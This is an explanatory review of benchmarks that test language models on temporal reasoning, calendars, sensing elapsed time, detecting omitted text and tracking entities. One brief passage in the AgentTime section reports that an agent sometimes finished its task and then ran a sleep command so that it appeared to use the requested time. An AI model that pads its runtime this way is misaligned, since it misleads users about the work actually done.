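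### What the first models got wrong

The original results are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy on the semantic part depended strongly on the type of graph:

| Graph | Average number of links | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, anonymised | 25 | 69% | 92% | 88% |
| Star | 34 | 60% | 80% | 74% |
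| Scale-free | 53 | 59% | 75% | 76% |
| Barabási–Albert | 144 | 49% | 63% | 63% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 316 | 42% | 49% | 61% |
| Stochastic block model | 368 | 42% | 51% | 58% |
| Complete | 620 | 34% | 40% | 53% |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that a graph's structure and size both matter, but size alone could explain most of the pattern in their figures. When the graphs are ranked by number of links, Claude's accuracy falls at every step, and the accuracy of each of the other two models falls at every step but one. The high scores on Wikidata graphs may be due to short texts. A test of structure alone would have to compare different graphs with the same number of facts.

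The order of the facts affected Claude's and Gemini's accuracy, even though it doesn't change the correct answers. Claude answered 46% of questions correctly when the facts were shuffled and 74% when the program sorted them by the entity after "of" and then by start time. Gemini rose from 63% to 75%, while GPT-4 stayed between 61% and 65% in all five orders. Sorting puts all the facts about E9 together in chronological order, so the entity that came before E4 is likely to be just above it, and a model can often find the answer by position, as with the Chelsea coaches.

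All three models did best when they only had to report when a relation started or ended (89–93% correct). They answered 53–55% of the questions about what came immediately before or after something correctly, and 24–36% of those requiring a full list in chronological order. The list scores are low partly because one missing entity makes the whole answer wrong. Gemini's lists contained on average 83% of the right entities, but it got 36% of these questions right.

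In the arithmetic part, the models got 74–90% of the time zone questions right but only 14–16% of those on durations. One duration question gives the birth dates of Stella (16 December 1999) and William (3 October 2000) and asks how old Stella was when William was 400 days old. There were 15 days left in 1999 after Stella's birth, and 3 October was the 277th day of 2000, so she is 292 days older and the answer is 692 days. A model that leaves out the leap day in 2000 will get 691. About 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers on durations, and 25% of Gemini's, were within a day of the right one. These models often used roughly the right method but made a small mistake in applying it.

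Some newer models are much better at this. *BeDiscovER* (2025) reports a score of 80.4% on the arithmetic part for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4's original scores average about 54%, weighted by the number of questions in each category. This comparison is rough because the prompts may have differed. *BeDiscovER* also reports 46.5% for a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters.

Qwen3-14B did far worse at ordering events in two collections of real documents. It scored 39.8 and 29.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned relations, and even the best general-purpose models scored below systems trained specifically for the task. Ordinary documents state few dates, and readers must infer much of the order from world knowledge, for instance that an investigation usually follows a crime. This knowledge is a legitimate part of the task, whereas Test of Time is designed to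 exclude it.

### Collections that mix recall with inference

Two widely used collections combine questions that rely on experience, such as how long a haircut normally takes, with questions that don't, such as adding 45 minutes to 3:20. One is TRAM, a multiple-choice test that Yuqing Wang and Yun Zhao published in 2024. Some of its questions involve arithmetic or the order of events, while others concern how often things happen or at what time of day. Guessing among four options gives a score of about 25%.

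*TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) brings together ten existing datasets and divides them into three levels: symbolic tasks such as date arithmetic, common sense about time, and relations between events. The paper describes temporal reasoning as a combination of arithmetic, logic and world knowledge, so an overall score on either collection can't show which of these a model is good at. Both collections consist of fixed, public questions, so later models may have seen them in training.

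### Checking the steps as well as the answer

*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses contamination by generating new problems from Allen's relations. Its program, TRACE, creates a consistent set of events and a text that gives some of the relations between them. The model then has to answer a yes-or-no question of the form "Is A after B?" about a relation that the text determines but doesn't state.

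TRACE controls difficulty with the score

D = n^1.75 × w

where n is the number of events and w is the average weight of the given relations. The weights run from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for "overlaps" and "during", on the grounds that the latter are harder to combine. A problem with three events and average relations scores about 10. The hardest of the six levels, 185, has 16 events and about 60 given relations. Zhou and colleagues generated 200 questions per level, or 1,200 in total, and tested eight reasoning models.

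The models had to write their reasoning as a list of claims, each giving two events and the relation between them. For every claim, a solver works out which relations the facts allow between those two events, and the claim is valid only if it matches that set exactly. Zhou and colleagues call a correct answer spurious if at least one claim is invalid.

For a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, this happened in 28% of all questions. Since the model got only 69% of the questions right, about two in five of its right answers came with an invalid step. The same calculation for all eight models gives the following averages over the six levels:

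| Model | Right answers | Right answers with only valid steps | Share of right answers with an invalid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.9% | 83.0% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.0% | 79.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.3% | 80.5% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 58.8% | 25% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.4% | 45.4% | 36% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.1% | 41.1% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.8% | 29.1% | 45% |
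| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.2% | 17.4% | 50% |

Zhou and colleagues report that performance falls almost linearly as difficulty rises, with an average correlation of −0.96. But they count a response as successful only if every step is valid, and harder problems need more steps, so small error rates per step add up, as they do in long plans. At the hardest level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the right answer 97.5% of the time, but all its steps were valid in only 75.5% of cases.

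DeepSeek-R1's score dropped at that level for a different reason. The test limited each response to 8,192 tokens, and the model reached that limit before finishing in 74 of 200 cases. It answered 125 of the other 126 correctly, so the drop is weak evidence about its ability to reason about time.

### How far to trust the written steps

A model can get a right answer from partly wrong reasoning without guessing, though Zhou and colleagues call the spurious answers guesses. Suppose the festival overlaps the strike, but the model wrongly concludes that the festival ended before the strike started. If asked whether the festival was after the strike, the model will still correctly answer no. Each relation that TRACE infers allows 13 questions, and the answer to 12 of them is no. A model can often reject a relation after working out only part of the order.

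The check can also reject sound reasoning. In the example with the concert, a careful reasoner might first write that the festival is before, meets or overlaps the strike, then use the concert to narrow this down. The first claim follows from the facts about the heatwave, but the solver used for checking already takes the concert into account, so it accepts only "overlaps". GPT-5-mini sometimes compared starting points directly and wrote that "Cs" is less than "Gs". Zhou and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the format allows only whole events and Allen's relations. However, their prompt defines those relations in the same notation, and comparing start and end points is a standard way to derive them.

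However, a model could copy a few of the given facts, all of them valid, and then guess. If the guess is right, the response counts as true reasoning, because the check doesn't require the steps to lead to the answer. Zhou and colleagues found models that merely rephrased the facts and then had to guess. A stricter check would remove every claim that the answer doesn't depend on and test whether the remaining claims prove the answer.

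A model might not have found its answer through the proof it gives, even if that proof is complete. The reasoning models wrote a long chain of thought before the list of steps that the solver checked, so the list may be a reconstruction. The two smallest models averaged 16 to 18 cases per level in which every step was valid but the final answer was wrong, so their answers can't simply have followed from their steps.

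In *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) extracted every calculation from the chains of thought in responses to Test of Time and checked whether its two sides were equal. Models whose calculations were correct more often also tended to give right answers, but the link was strong only in smaller models and the Llama family, and weakest in Qwen models. This makes sense, since a model can subtract correctly but use the wrong dates. So while a wrong step is good evidence of a mistake somewhere, valid steps are weaker evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer.

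### Knowing a calendar and calculating with it

A question about dates may be hard because the model doesn't know a convention or can't apply it. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests models on questions that require two calendars. For example, if today is 1 July 2025, what is the date in the Persian calendar ten days later? Adding ten days gives 11 July. The model then has to know that the Persian year 1404 began on 21 March and that its first six months have 31 days each. Since 11 July is 112 days after the first day of the year, or three full months and 19 days, the answer is the 20th of the fourth month, Tir.

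SPAN tests date calculations across the Gregorian, Persian, Islamic, Hebrew, Chinese lunar and Shaka calendars, with reference dates from 1960 to 2060. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5% accuracy. The calculations involved adding or subtracting at most ten days, ten weeks or five years, so that step can't be the main difficulty.

Accuracy dropped sharply for future dates, which suggests that the models partly relied on remembered pairs of dates. Once a model knows the rules of the Persian calendar, a date in 2055 is about as easy to convert as one in 1995, but past dates are much more likely to appear in the training data with their equivalents in another calendar. Four of the six models also did better on questions about festivals than on questions about ordinary dates. Miao and colleagues suspect this is because festival dates are common in the training data,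 but many festivals also have a fixed date in their own calendar, which removes the need to count days.

GPT-4o scored 95.3% when it could write code and call a function that converts dates. It must have understood the questions well enough to express them in code, so most of its errors without the function come from the conversion. But the function supplies both the rules and the calculation, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-4o lacked the rules or miscalculated. OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length without the function, scored 59.3%. Extra reasoning can't supply a rule that a model never learned, so calculation probably accounts for part of the difference between o1 and unaided GPT-4o, although o1 may also know more about calendars. Web search barely helped GPT-4o.

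A cleaner test would put the rules of each calendar in the prompt and compare results with and without code. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (2026) uses a similar design. It tests GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with web search, with a code tool, with both and with neither. Open models receive the same search results as fixed text, so they don't have to be good at searching.

SPAN also has an avoidable flaw. Some of its questions ask whether two dates are equivalent, and the right answer is always yes. Models scored between 3 and 37 percentage points higher on these than on questions that ask for a date. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the 50% chance of guessing right, but a model that always answers yes would score 100%, so the difference may mostly reflect each model's tendency to answer yes.

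### Which control removes which shortcut

Each of these tests closes off some ways of finding the answer without temporal reasoning, and most of the controls bring a difficulty of their own:

| Control | Shortcut it removes | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entities and dates | Remembering the events | Codes like E69 and R17 may confuse a model that can reason about time |
| Shuffled facts | Taking the answer from a neighbouring line | A model may fail to find the relevant facts in a long text |
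| Newly generated items | Remembering questions and answers | A model may have practised on the same templates |
| Equal numbers of yes and no answers | Always giving the same answer | Guessing still gives 50% |
| Checks on each step | Reaching the right answer through a wrong relation | The steps may not be how the model found the answer |

Tests with invented names would reveal more if a model answered the same questions twice, once with real names and once with codes. As with renamed planning puzzles, though, a lower score with codes would be ambiguous, since real names may help either because the model remembers the events or because the names are easier to tell apart.

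Keeping the real names but changing the dates would distinguish between these explanations. The Chelsea list could say that Potter stayed until June 2023 and leave out Lampard's second spell. A model that uses the list would then name Potter as the coach before Pochettino, while one that relies on memory would still name Lampard.

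## Locating the present and judging elapsed time

The questions about Chelsea's coaches include every date needed to answer them. But a user may also ask what day it is, whether a train time from earlier in the conversation still holds, or how long a job will take. These answers depend on the current time and the model's speed, and the conversation may include neither.

A model's training data stop at a cutoff date, which gives it a rough idea of the year. The context may contain a date or timestamps, and the amount of text in it is a loose guide to how long that text took to write. Agents, which are models that can run commands or use tools, can sometimes check a clock. Without a clock, a model has no access to its own speed or to the time it has spent on an answer, as Garikaparthi points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026). The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre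 chip and 20 seconds on a consumer one.

Suppose a user asks a model at 9:00 when the next train leaves, is told 9:05, and asks again at 9:40. If the model repeats its first answer, it may have had no sign that time had passed. It may have had timestamps but failed to infer that the 9:05 had left, or it may have worked this out in its chain of thought and still given the old answer. Testers can tell these cases apart by adding timestamps and, if the answer stays the same, reading the chain of thought.

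### The current year

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared two ways of finding out which year a model treats as the present. They asked it directly, and they had it continue phrases like "In 1960 there", where "was" implies that 1960 is over. In the second test, they looked for the first year at which present and future verbs became more likely than past ones. In 13 models trained only to predict text, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

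The end of a model's training data is a sensible guess for the current date, but it is usually too early because people keep using models long after training. The error comes from missing information, so developers can correct it by putting the date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation.

Van Adrichem and colleagues stated the current year in the prompt, using 351 years between 1900 and 2250. A small OLMo2 model that they had trained with such prompts named the given year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model named 1988 as the current year but used tenses as if it were 2022. Qwen3.5-27B named the right year every time, and its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases. These models can repeat the date but often don't infer what it implies for other sentences, so a correct answer to "What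 year is it?" may be mere copying.

The tense a model chooses seems to reflect simple statistics of its training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed phrases like "In 1960 there" in samples of OLMo2's training text. The counts alone implied a present year of 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second. The 7-billion-parameter model's verbs implied 2022 and 2024 for the same stages.

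### Similar years and the Weber–Fechner law

According to the Weber–Fechner law, the perceived strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical strength. If someone can barely tell 100 grams from 102, they need a difference of about 20 grams at 1,000. A step from 100 to 200 grams feels as large as one from 1,000 to 2,000, because both double the weight.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, report that larger models follow this law when they compare years, with distance from the present in place of weight. For two years i and j on the same side of a reference year R, the predicted difference is

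d(i, j) = | ln |R − i| − ln |R − j| |

With R = 2025, the years 2015 and 2005 are 10 and 20 years away, so they differ by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The years 1825 and 1625 differ by the same amount, because they are 200 and 400 years away. But 1825 and 1815 differ by only 0.05, so the decade between them counts for about a fourteenth as much as the decade from 2005 to 2015.

Li and colleagues had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted three formulas to the ratings, one using a reference year, one using the plain logarithm of the year, and one using the number of digits that differ between the two years. The reference-year formula fitted best for six of the 12 models, although for one of those six it explained almost none of the variation. It explained 54% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and 58% in Llama-3.1-70B's. The plain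 logarithm fitted better for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researchers chose 2025 as the reference point instead of estimating it from the ratings. In a separate analysis, they looked for the period in which the models rated neighbouring years as least similar. The result was fairly clear for five models, at 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024. The evidence therefore supports a reference point in recent decades more strongly than one at 2025 specifically.

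Even this pattern in the similarity ratings may not reflect a sense of the present. Training text mentions recent years far more often than 1640 or 2340. A model may have learned many distinct things about 2008 and 2012 but very little about 1640 and 1644, so it would rate the second pair as more alike. A model with no representation of the present would then produce roughly the same curve of ratings.

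To separate the two explanations, researchers could count how often an open model's training data mention each year, then compare pairs of years that are equally far from the present but differ in frequency. Well-known years such as 1945 would be useful. If frequency drives the ratings, the ratings should vary with the counts.

Li and colleagues did not run this control, but when they replaced the word "year" with "number" in the prompt, the plain logarithm fitted best for most models. The effect therefore depends on more than the digits. This is still compatible with the frequency explanation, because the word "year" would also bring up whatever a model has learned about each year. For GPT-4o, the formula with 2025 fitted best even when the prompt asked about numbers.

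Li and colleagues also examined three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The formula with 2025 accounted for up to 64% of the variation in the distances between years, slightly more than it did for any of the twelve models' ratings. They conclude that models construct their own view of time from a structure in the training text. This is compatible with the frequency explanation, since embedding models learn from text too.

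The counts by van Adrichem and colleagues weakly support it. In OLMo2's training text, the year that most often followed "In" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. Three of the five estimated reference points are closer to these peaks than to 2025, but the estimates come from models with different training data.

### Noticing a delay

A model that has the correct date can still fail to account for how much time has passed since the last message. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in 76 settings, from stock prices to published regulations. In each conversation, the model could answer the last question from earlier messages or call a tool for fresh data. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question. People judged which response was better, and the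 researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

The score averages a model's accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't, so a model that always calls the tool gets 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, but this shows little about the models' abilities because they weren't told how much time had passed. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Most called the tool more often whether or not they needed it, as if a timestamp were a general reminder to check.

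Telling the models the length of the gap hardly helped, so subtracting one time from another doesn't seem to be their main difficulty. They more often failed to infer what the gap meant for the earlier answer. In six Qwen3 models, fewer than 4% of the chains of thought contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time.

Some errors were failures to act on a correct inference. In 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's unnecessary tool calls, its chain of thought had concluded that it should answer directly. The share was below 8% in the models with at least 8 billion parameters.

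Reminding models that time passes had almost no effect. Examples showing when a time gap calls for new data substantially helped o3 and o4-mini, but not most other models. Small open models improved a lot after training on part of the dataset. They may have learned to account for delays, or only learned what these judges consider out of date. The 18 models tested are now old, so current agents may do better.

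In longer conversations, the models called tools more often, with or without timestamps. They may have been using the number of messages as a measure of time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, tested a similar shortcut directly. They showed models two chatbot answers of different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. In some versions, timestamps showed that the longer answer had taken less time. The table gives the share of correct judgements:

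| Model | No timestamps | Timestamps agree with length | Timestamps contradict length | Contradiction, with token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 81% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 77% | 48% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% | 97% | 83% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 94% | 74% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 92% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Only the last two are reasoning models. The others had the information but often failed to draw the right conclusion from it. In the hardest version, Qwen2.5-72B cited the timestamps in 93% of its explanations, but only about half of those judgements were right. Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence that models can perceive the passage of time. However, the correct answers require only general knowledge about text length or a comparison of written times, and don't depend on how much time passes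 for the model itself.

### Urgency and real deadlines

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to quiz questions. This shortened answers by about 5 to 11% on average, depending on the dataset, with little loss of accuracy. They call this effect "temporal empathy", but in an appendix they consider a simpler explanation. Words like "quick" and "brief" often occur together in text, so a model may write less without any idea of how long its answer takes. One control would be to tell the model that its answer will arrive at the same time whatever its length. A model that reasons about time would then have no need to be brief.

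The same doubt applies to their third experiment, a game in which the model has to find a bomb on a grid. Every token of reasoning used up simulated time, and each prompt stated how many seconds remained. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B reasoned less as the countdown went on, but their reasoning stayed about the same length in a version without a time limit. They evidently responded to the countdown, but they didn't have to keep track of time themselves because the remaining time was in every prompt.

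Most game-based tests pause while the model responds, which hides the effect of a slow decision. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) therefore compares the same agents and tasks under different clocks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) gives an example from Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. The model's reasoning leads to a safe move when the game waits, but when the game advances after a fixed number of tokens, the same reasoning is unfinished and the model makes no move. The model may have lacked information about how many tokens it had, or it may have had that information and failed to act on it, reasoning at length anyway.

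*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) also measures time in tokens, so its results don't depend on hardware. In its experiments with DeepSeek models, a system that ran quick and slow reasoning in parallel did better than either alone.

When a test uses a real clock, delays outside the model also affect whether answers arrive on time. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model answered 600 accept-or-reject problems with and without extended reasoning. With a 2.1-second deadline, 98.8% of answers without reasoning arrived in time, compared with 54.5% of those with it. Reasoning had a clearer advantage when the deadline was 60 seconds. The experimenters chose the mode, so a late answer doesn't show that the model misjudged the time. In another experiment, the clock started as soon as a laboratory measurement was available. Delays from preparing and pacing the requests then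 caused at least 96.5% of answers to miss the shorter deadline in both modes.

### How long a model's own work takes

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's estimates were typically about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's were nearly four times. The estimates of two small open models were not clearly related to the actual times. Estimates made after the tasks were not much better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for longer jobs that had taken ten minutes.

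These errors mainly show missing information, since the models had neither a clock nor a figure for their own speed. When asked which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, they were almost always right. But when Garikaparthi selected pairs in which the supposedly harder task finished sooner, GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 right. This suggests that it judges time by difficulty, although in one of these pairs the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, a difference that hardly matters in practice.

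Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, made sure that agents could check the time. They asked three recent agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a given period, from about a minute to 60 hours:

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
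| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable usually ran over the shortest requested times and stopped short of the longest. People similarly overestimate short periods and underestimate long ones, a pattern known as Vierordt's law. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give a simpler explanation for Fable's behaviour: it mostly takes as long as the task needs. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked about 8.5 times longer on open-ended tasks, where there is always more to improve, but only about 1.6 times longer on the rest.

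Fable could check the time, so lack of a clock can't explain why it stopped when it did. It seems to stop when it judges the task finished, which would mean that it failed to follow the instruction, not that it misjudged the time. Confirming this would require showing that it had an accurate estimate of the time when it stopped.

Astra's better timing doesn't imply an internal clock either. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed time cues from the record of a finished run, Astra's typical error in estimating the run's length grew 2.5-fold, Sol's fivefold and Fable's 1.9-fold. An agent can also keep to the requested time without working throughout. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep.

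## Noticing what is missing and what has been removed

A conversation without timestamps doesn't show how much time has passed, and a copy of a poem doesn't show which lines were deleted, but a model that also has the original poem can compare the two. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 4,302 pairs of original and shortened texts and asked them to list what was missing from the second text. The texts were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, written as lists of lines to add or delete. Each copy was missing about a tenth of the lines or numbers. Prompts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is short for these models.

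### How the models scored

The benchmark uses a score called F1. Precision is the share of the listed lines that really are missing, and recall is the share of the missing lines that the model listed. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten lines of a 100-line poem are missing, and a model lists twelve lines as missing, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 is 73%. A model that copies out the whole original has 100% recall, but its precision is 10% and its F1 is 18%.

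These are some of the results:

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4% | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
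| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% |

Some of the number sequences rise or fall in equal steps, so a model can work out that 121 is missing from 117, 125, 129, 133 without the original. Only the sequences in random order require comparison with the original, and the main results combine both kinds.

Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that several deletions in a row are easier to write out than scattered ones. But F1 scoring could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always finds 90% of the missing lines and lists five others by mistake. Its F1 is 90% when 50 lines are missing and 75% when ten are missing, although it is equally good at noticing omissions in both cases.

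### Does attention explain the difficulty?

Fu and colleagues ran two controls on three of the models. In the first, they inserted lines instead of deleting them. All three models found the extra lines in poems almost perfectly, with an F1 of about 99.5%, and scored between 86% and 97% on pull requests. However, the researchers took the inserted lines from Harry Potter material and told the models in the prompt to expect this. A model can pick them out of an old poem or code by their topic, without comparing the two texts. A fairer control would insert lines from another poem in the same style.

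In the second control, they marked each gap in the copy with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or ten underscores. This raised F1 by an average of 35.7% relative to the original scores. With the "missing line" placeholder, F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Fu and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes from attention. Attention can pick out a line that is present, but a deleted line leaves no token in the copy to pick out. On this view, the placeholder helps because it supplies a token.

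But the placeholder also reveals where the gap is, so the model only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy the next one. That would make the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty. Putting the same marker after every line, whether or not anything is missing there, would give the model something to attend to without revealing the gaps.

The missing line is still in the original, so the task amounts to listing the original lines that have no match in the copy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could do this quickly.

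The order of the two texts may also matter, because the original comes first and each token can draw only on earlier ones. When a model processes a line inserted in the copy, it can already compare that line with the original and find no match. When it processes a line of the original that is missing from the copy, the copy hasn't appeared yet. Giving the copy first would reverse this. If deletions then became as easy to find as insertions, the order of the texts would explain the difficulty of finding deletions better than the lack of a token at the gap.

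A model that writes a chain of thought could check each line of the original against the copy. On average, the reasoning models wrote nearly three times as many tokens as the original contained. Yet reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score by only 7.6 percentage points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by only 2.7. These models had room to compare the texts line by line but evidently could not do so reliably.

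### Scores for newer models

Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, has since done much better on two of the three kinds of text. For *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rebuild the test from its published description and run it on this model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but 44.7% on pull requests.

The model scored low on pull requests because it reported many lines that were still there. It found 99.9% of the deleted lines, but it listed about 13 lines per item when fewer than four were missing. If the missing lines were a tenth of all the changed lines, a random list of 13 changed lines would have included only about a third of them, so the model was not simply guessing. When a more general prompt didn't tell it to consider only the changed lines, it listed 26 lines per item and scored 23.4%.

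In the first full run with the original prompts, F1 over all items combined was 71.3%. It rose to 96.1% after Benjelloun and colleagues had the agent split the job into smaller batches, check the output and rerun parts of it. The final figures may therefore be higher than the model would achieve in a single attempt.

The AbsenceBench website still lists only the original 14 models, so its leaderboard doesn't show how the models of 2026 perform. The benchmark's title, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, already seems out of date for poems and number sequences.

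### AI judges and missing facts

Someone who checks a report rarely has a complete version to compare it with. Some AI systems listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, and a second model, known as a judge, can then check the draft against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well such judges notice omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a version with one flaw. The flaw was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

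A good judge should give the flawed note a lower score than the sound one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. When the judges saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. Changing the wording and voting among several answers did not solve the problem.

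Part of the difficulty may be deciding what belongs in a note. A concise note can omit some of what the patient said, so a judge may notice a missing fact but consider it unimportant. When Fox and colleagues asked two advanced models to grade the importance of details without written criteria, the models agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. But about half of the removed facts counted as critical under the written criteria that the researchers then introduced, so this difficulty can't explain all the failures.

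Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. With a single prompt for both steps, they caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. With the steps performed separately, they caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. They still missed most omissions either way, especially when the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere.

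This improvement fits the attention-based explanation, because the list gives the model a piece of text for each fact. It fits equally well with the idea that models don't go through the facts one by one unless a prompt makes them.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models reviewed answer keys. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rates were 30% for wrongly included answers and 9% for missing ones, and the 9% was not clearly different from zero.

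Another of their experiments suggests that how a model works through a task greatly affects its performance. Models had to pick out all the words in a short list that met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. They were better at judging words one at a time than at writing the complete set. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap in F1 between the two methods shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning doesn't change how attention works, so a fixed limit of attention can't explain that gap. Picking words by a rule is a different task from finding deleted lines, but both require checking every candidate.

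People can also find omissions hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a test in which people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for flaws in written reasoning about images. Missing steps were the hardest kind of flaw for both groups to find. But Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A reader can see an error in the text but has to work out what should have been there to find an omission. This is true of any reader, so the results for AI judges aren't by themselves evidence of a weakness of attention.

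### Keeping track of what is in a box

When something in a story is removed, such as a coin taken out of its box, a model has to leave it out of its answer despite having read about it. Researchers test this as part of entity tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of where things are.

The standard test is the boxes task that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, give an example with seven boxes. The text describes the contents of each, and then someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1:

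| Box | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple | nothing |
| 1 | peach | peach, watch, apple |
| 2 | clock, jar | clock |
| 3 | television | television |
| 4 | brain | brain |
| 5 | book | book |
| 6 | pin | pin |

The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". A program that repeats the initial description would be right about four of the seven boxes (Boxes 3 to 6) without tracking anything. Kim and Schuster therefore reported scores separately by how many of the changes affected the box.

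Kim and Schuster designed the task to avoid surface patterns in earlier tests, which used beakers of coloured liquid and text adventure games. In those tests, a model can guess some answers from a single word. If someone drains a beaker, for example, it is probably empty. A model can also rely on ordinary associations, since food in a story about a kitchen is likely to be in the fridge. The new task uses numbered boxes, which have no typical contents. Kim and Schuster also warned that models can learn to fill in a template if the examples they learn from are too similar to the test items.

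Of the models that Kim and Schuster tested without further training, only the GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on large amounts of code, could track changes to the boxes. Tang and colleagues cite later work in which training on code significantly improved entity tracking. Programs constantly assign new values to variables, so models could plausibly learn to track changing states from code, though these results don't show what process the models learned.

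### Removed from one box or from everywhere

Tang and colleagues examined that process in open models, mainly CodeLlama-13B. They first trained probes on its activations. At the last word before the answer, the probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But probes for the location of every object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing.

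The model therefore seems to gather the relevant information when it reaches the question, rather than keeping a record of all the boxes as it reads. This counts as entity tracking if the term means giving the right answers, but not if it requires an up-to-date record.

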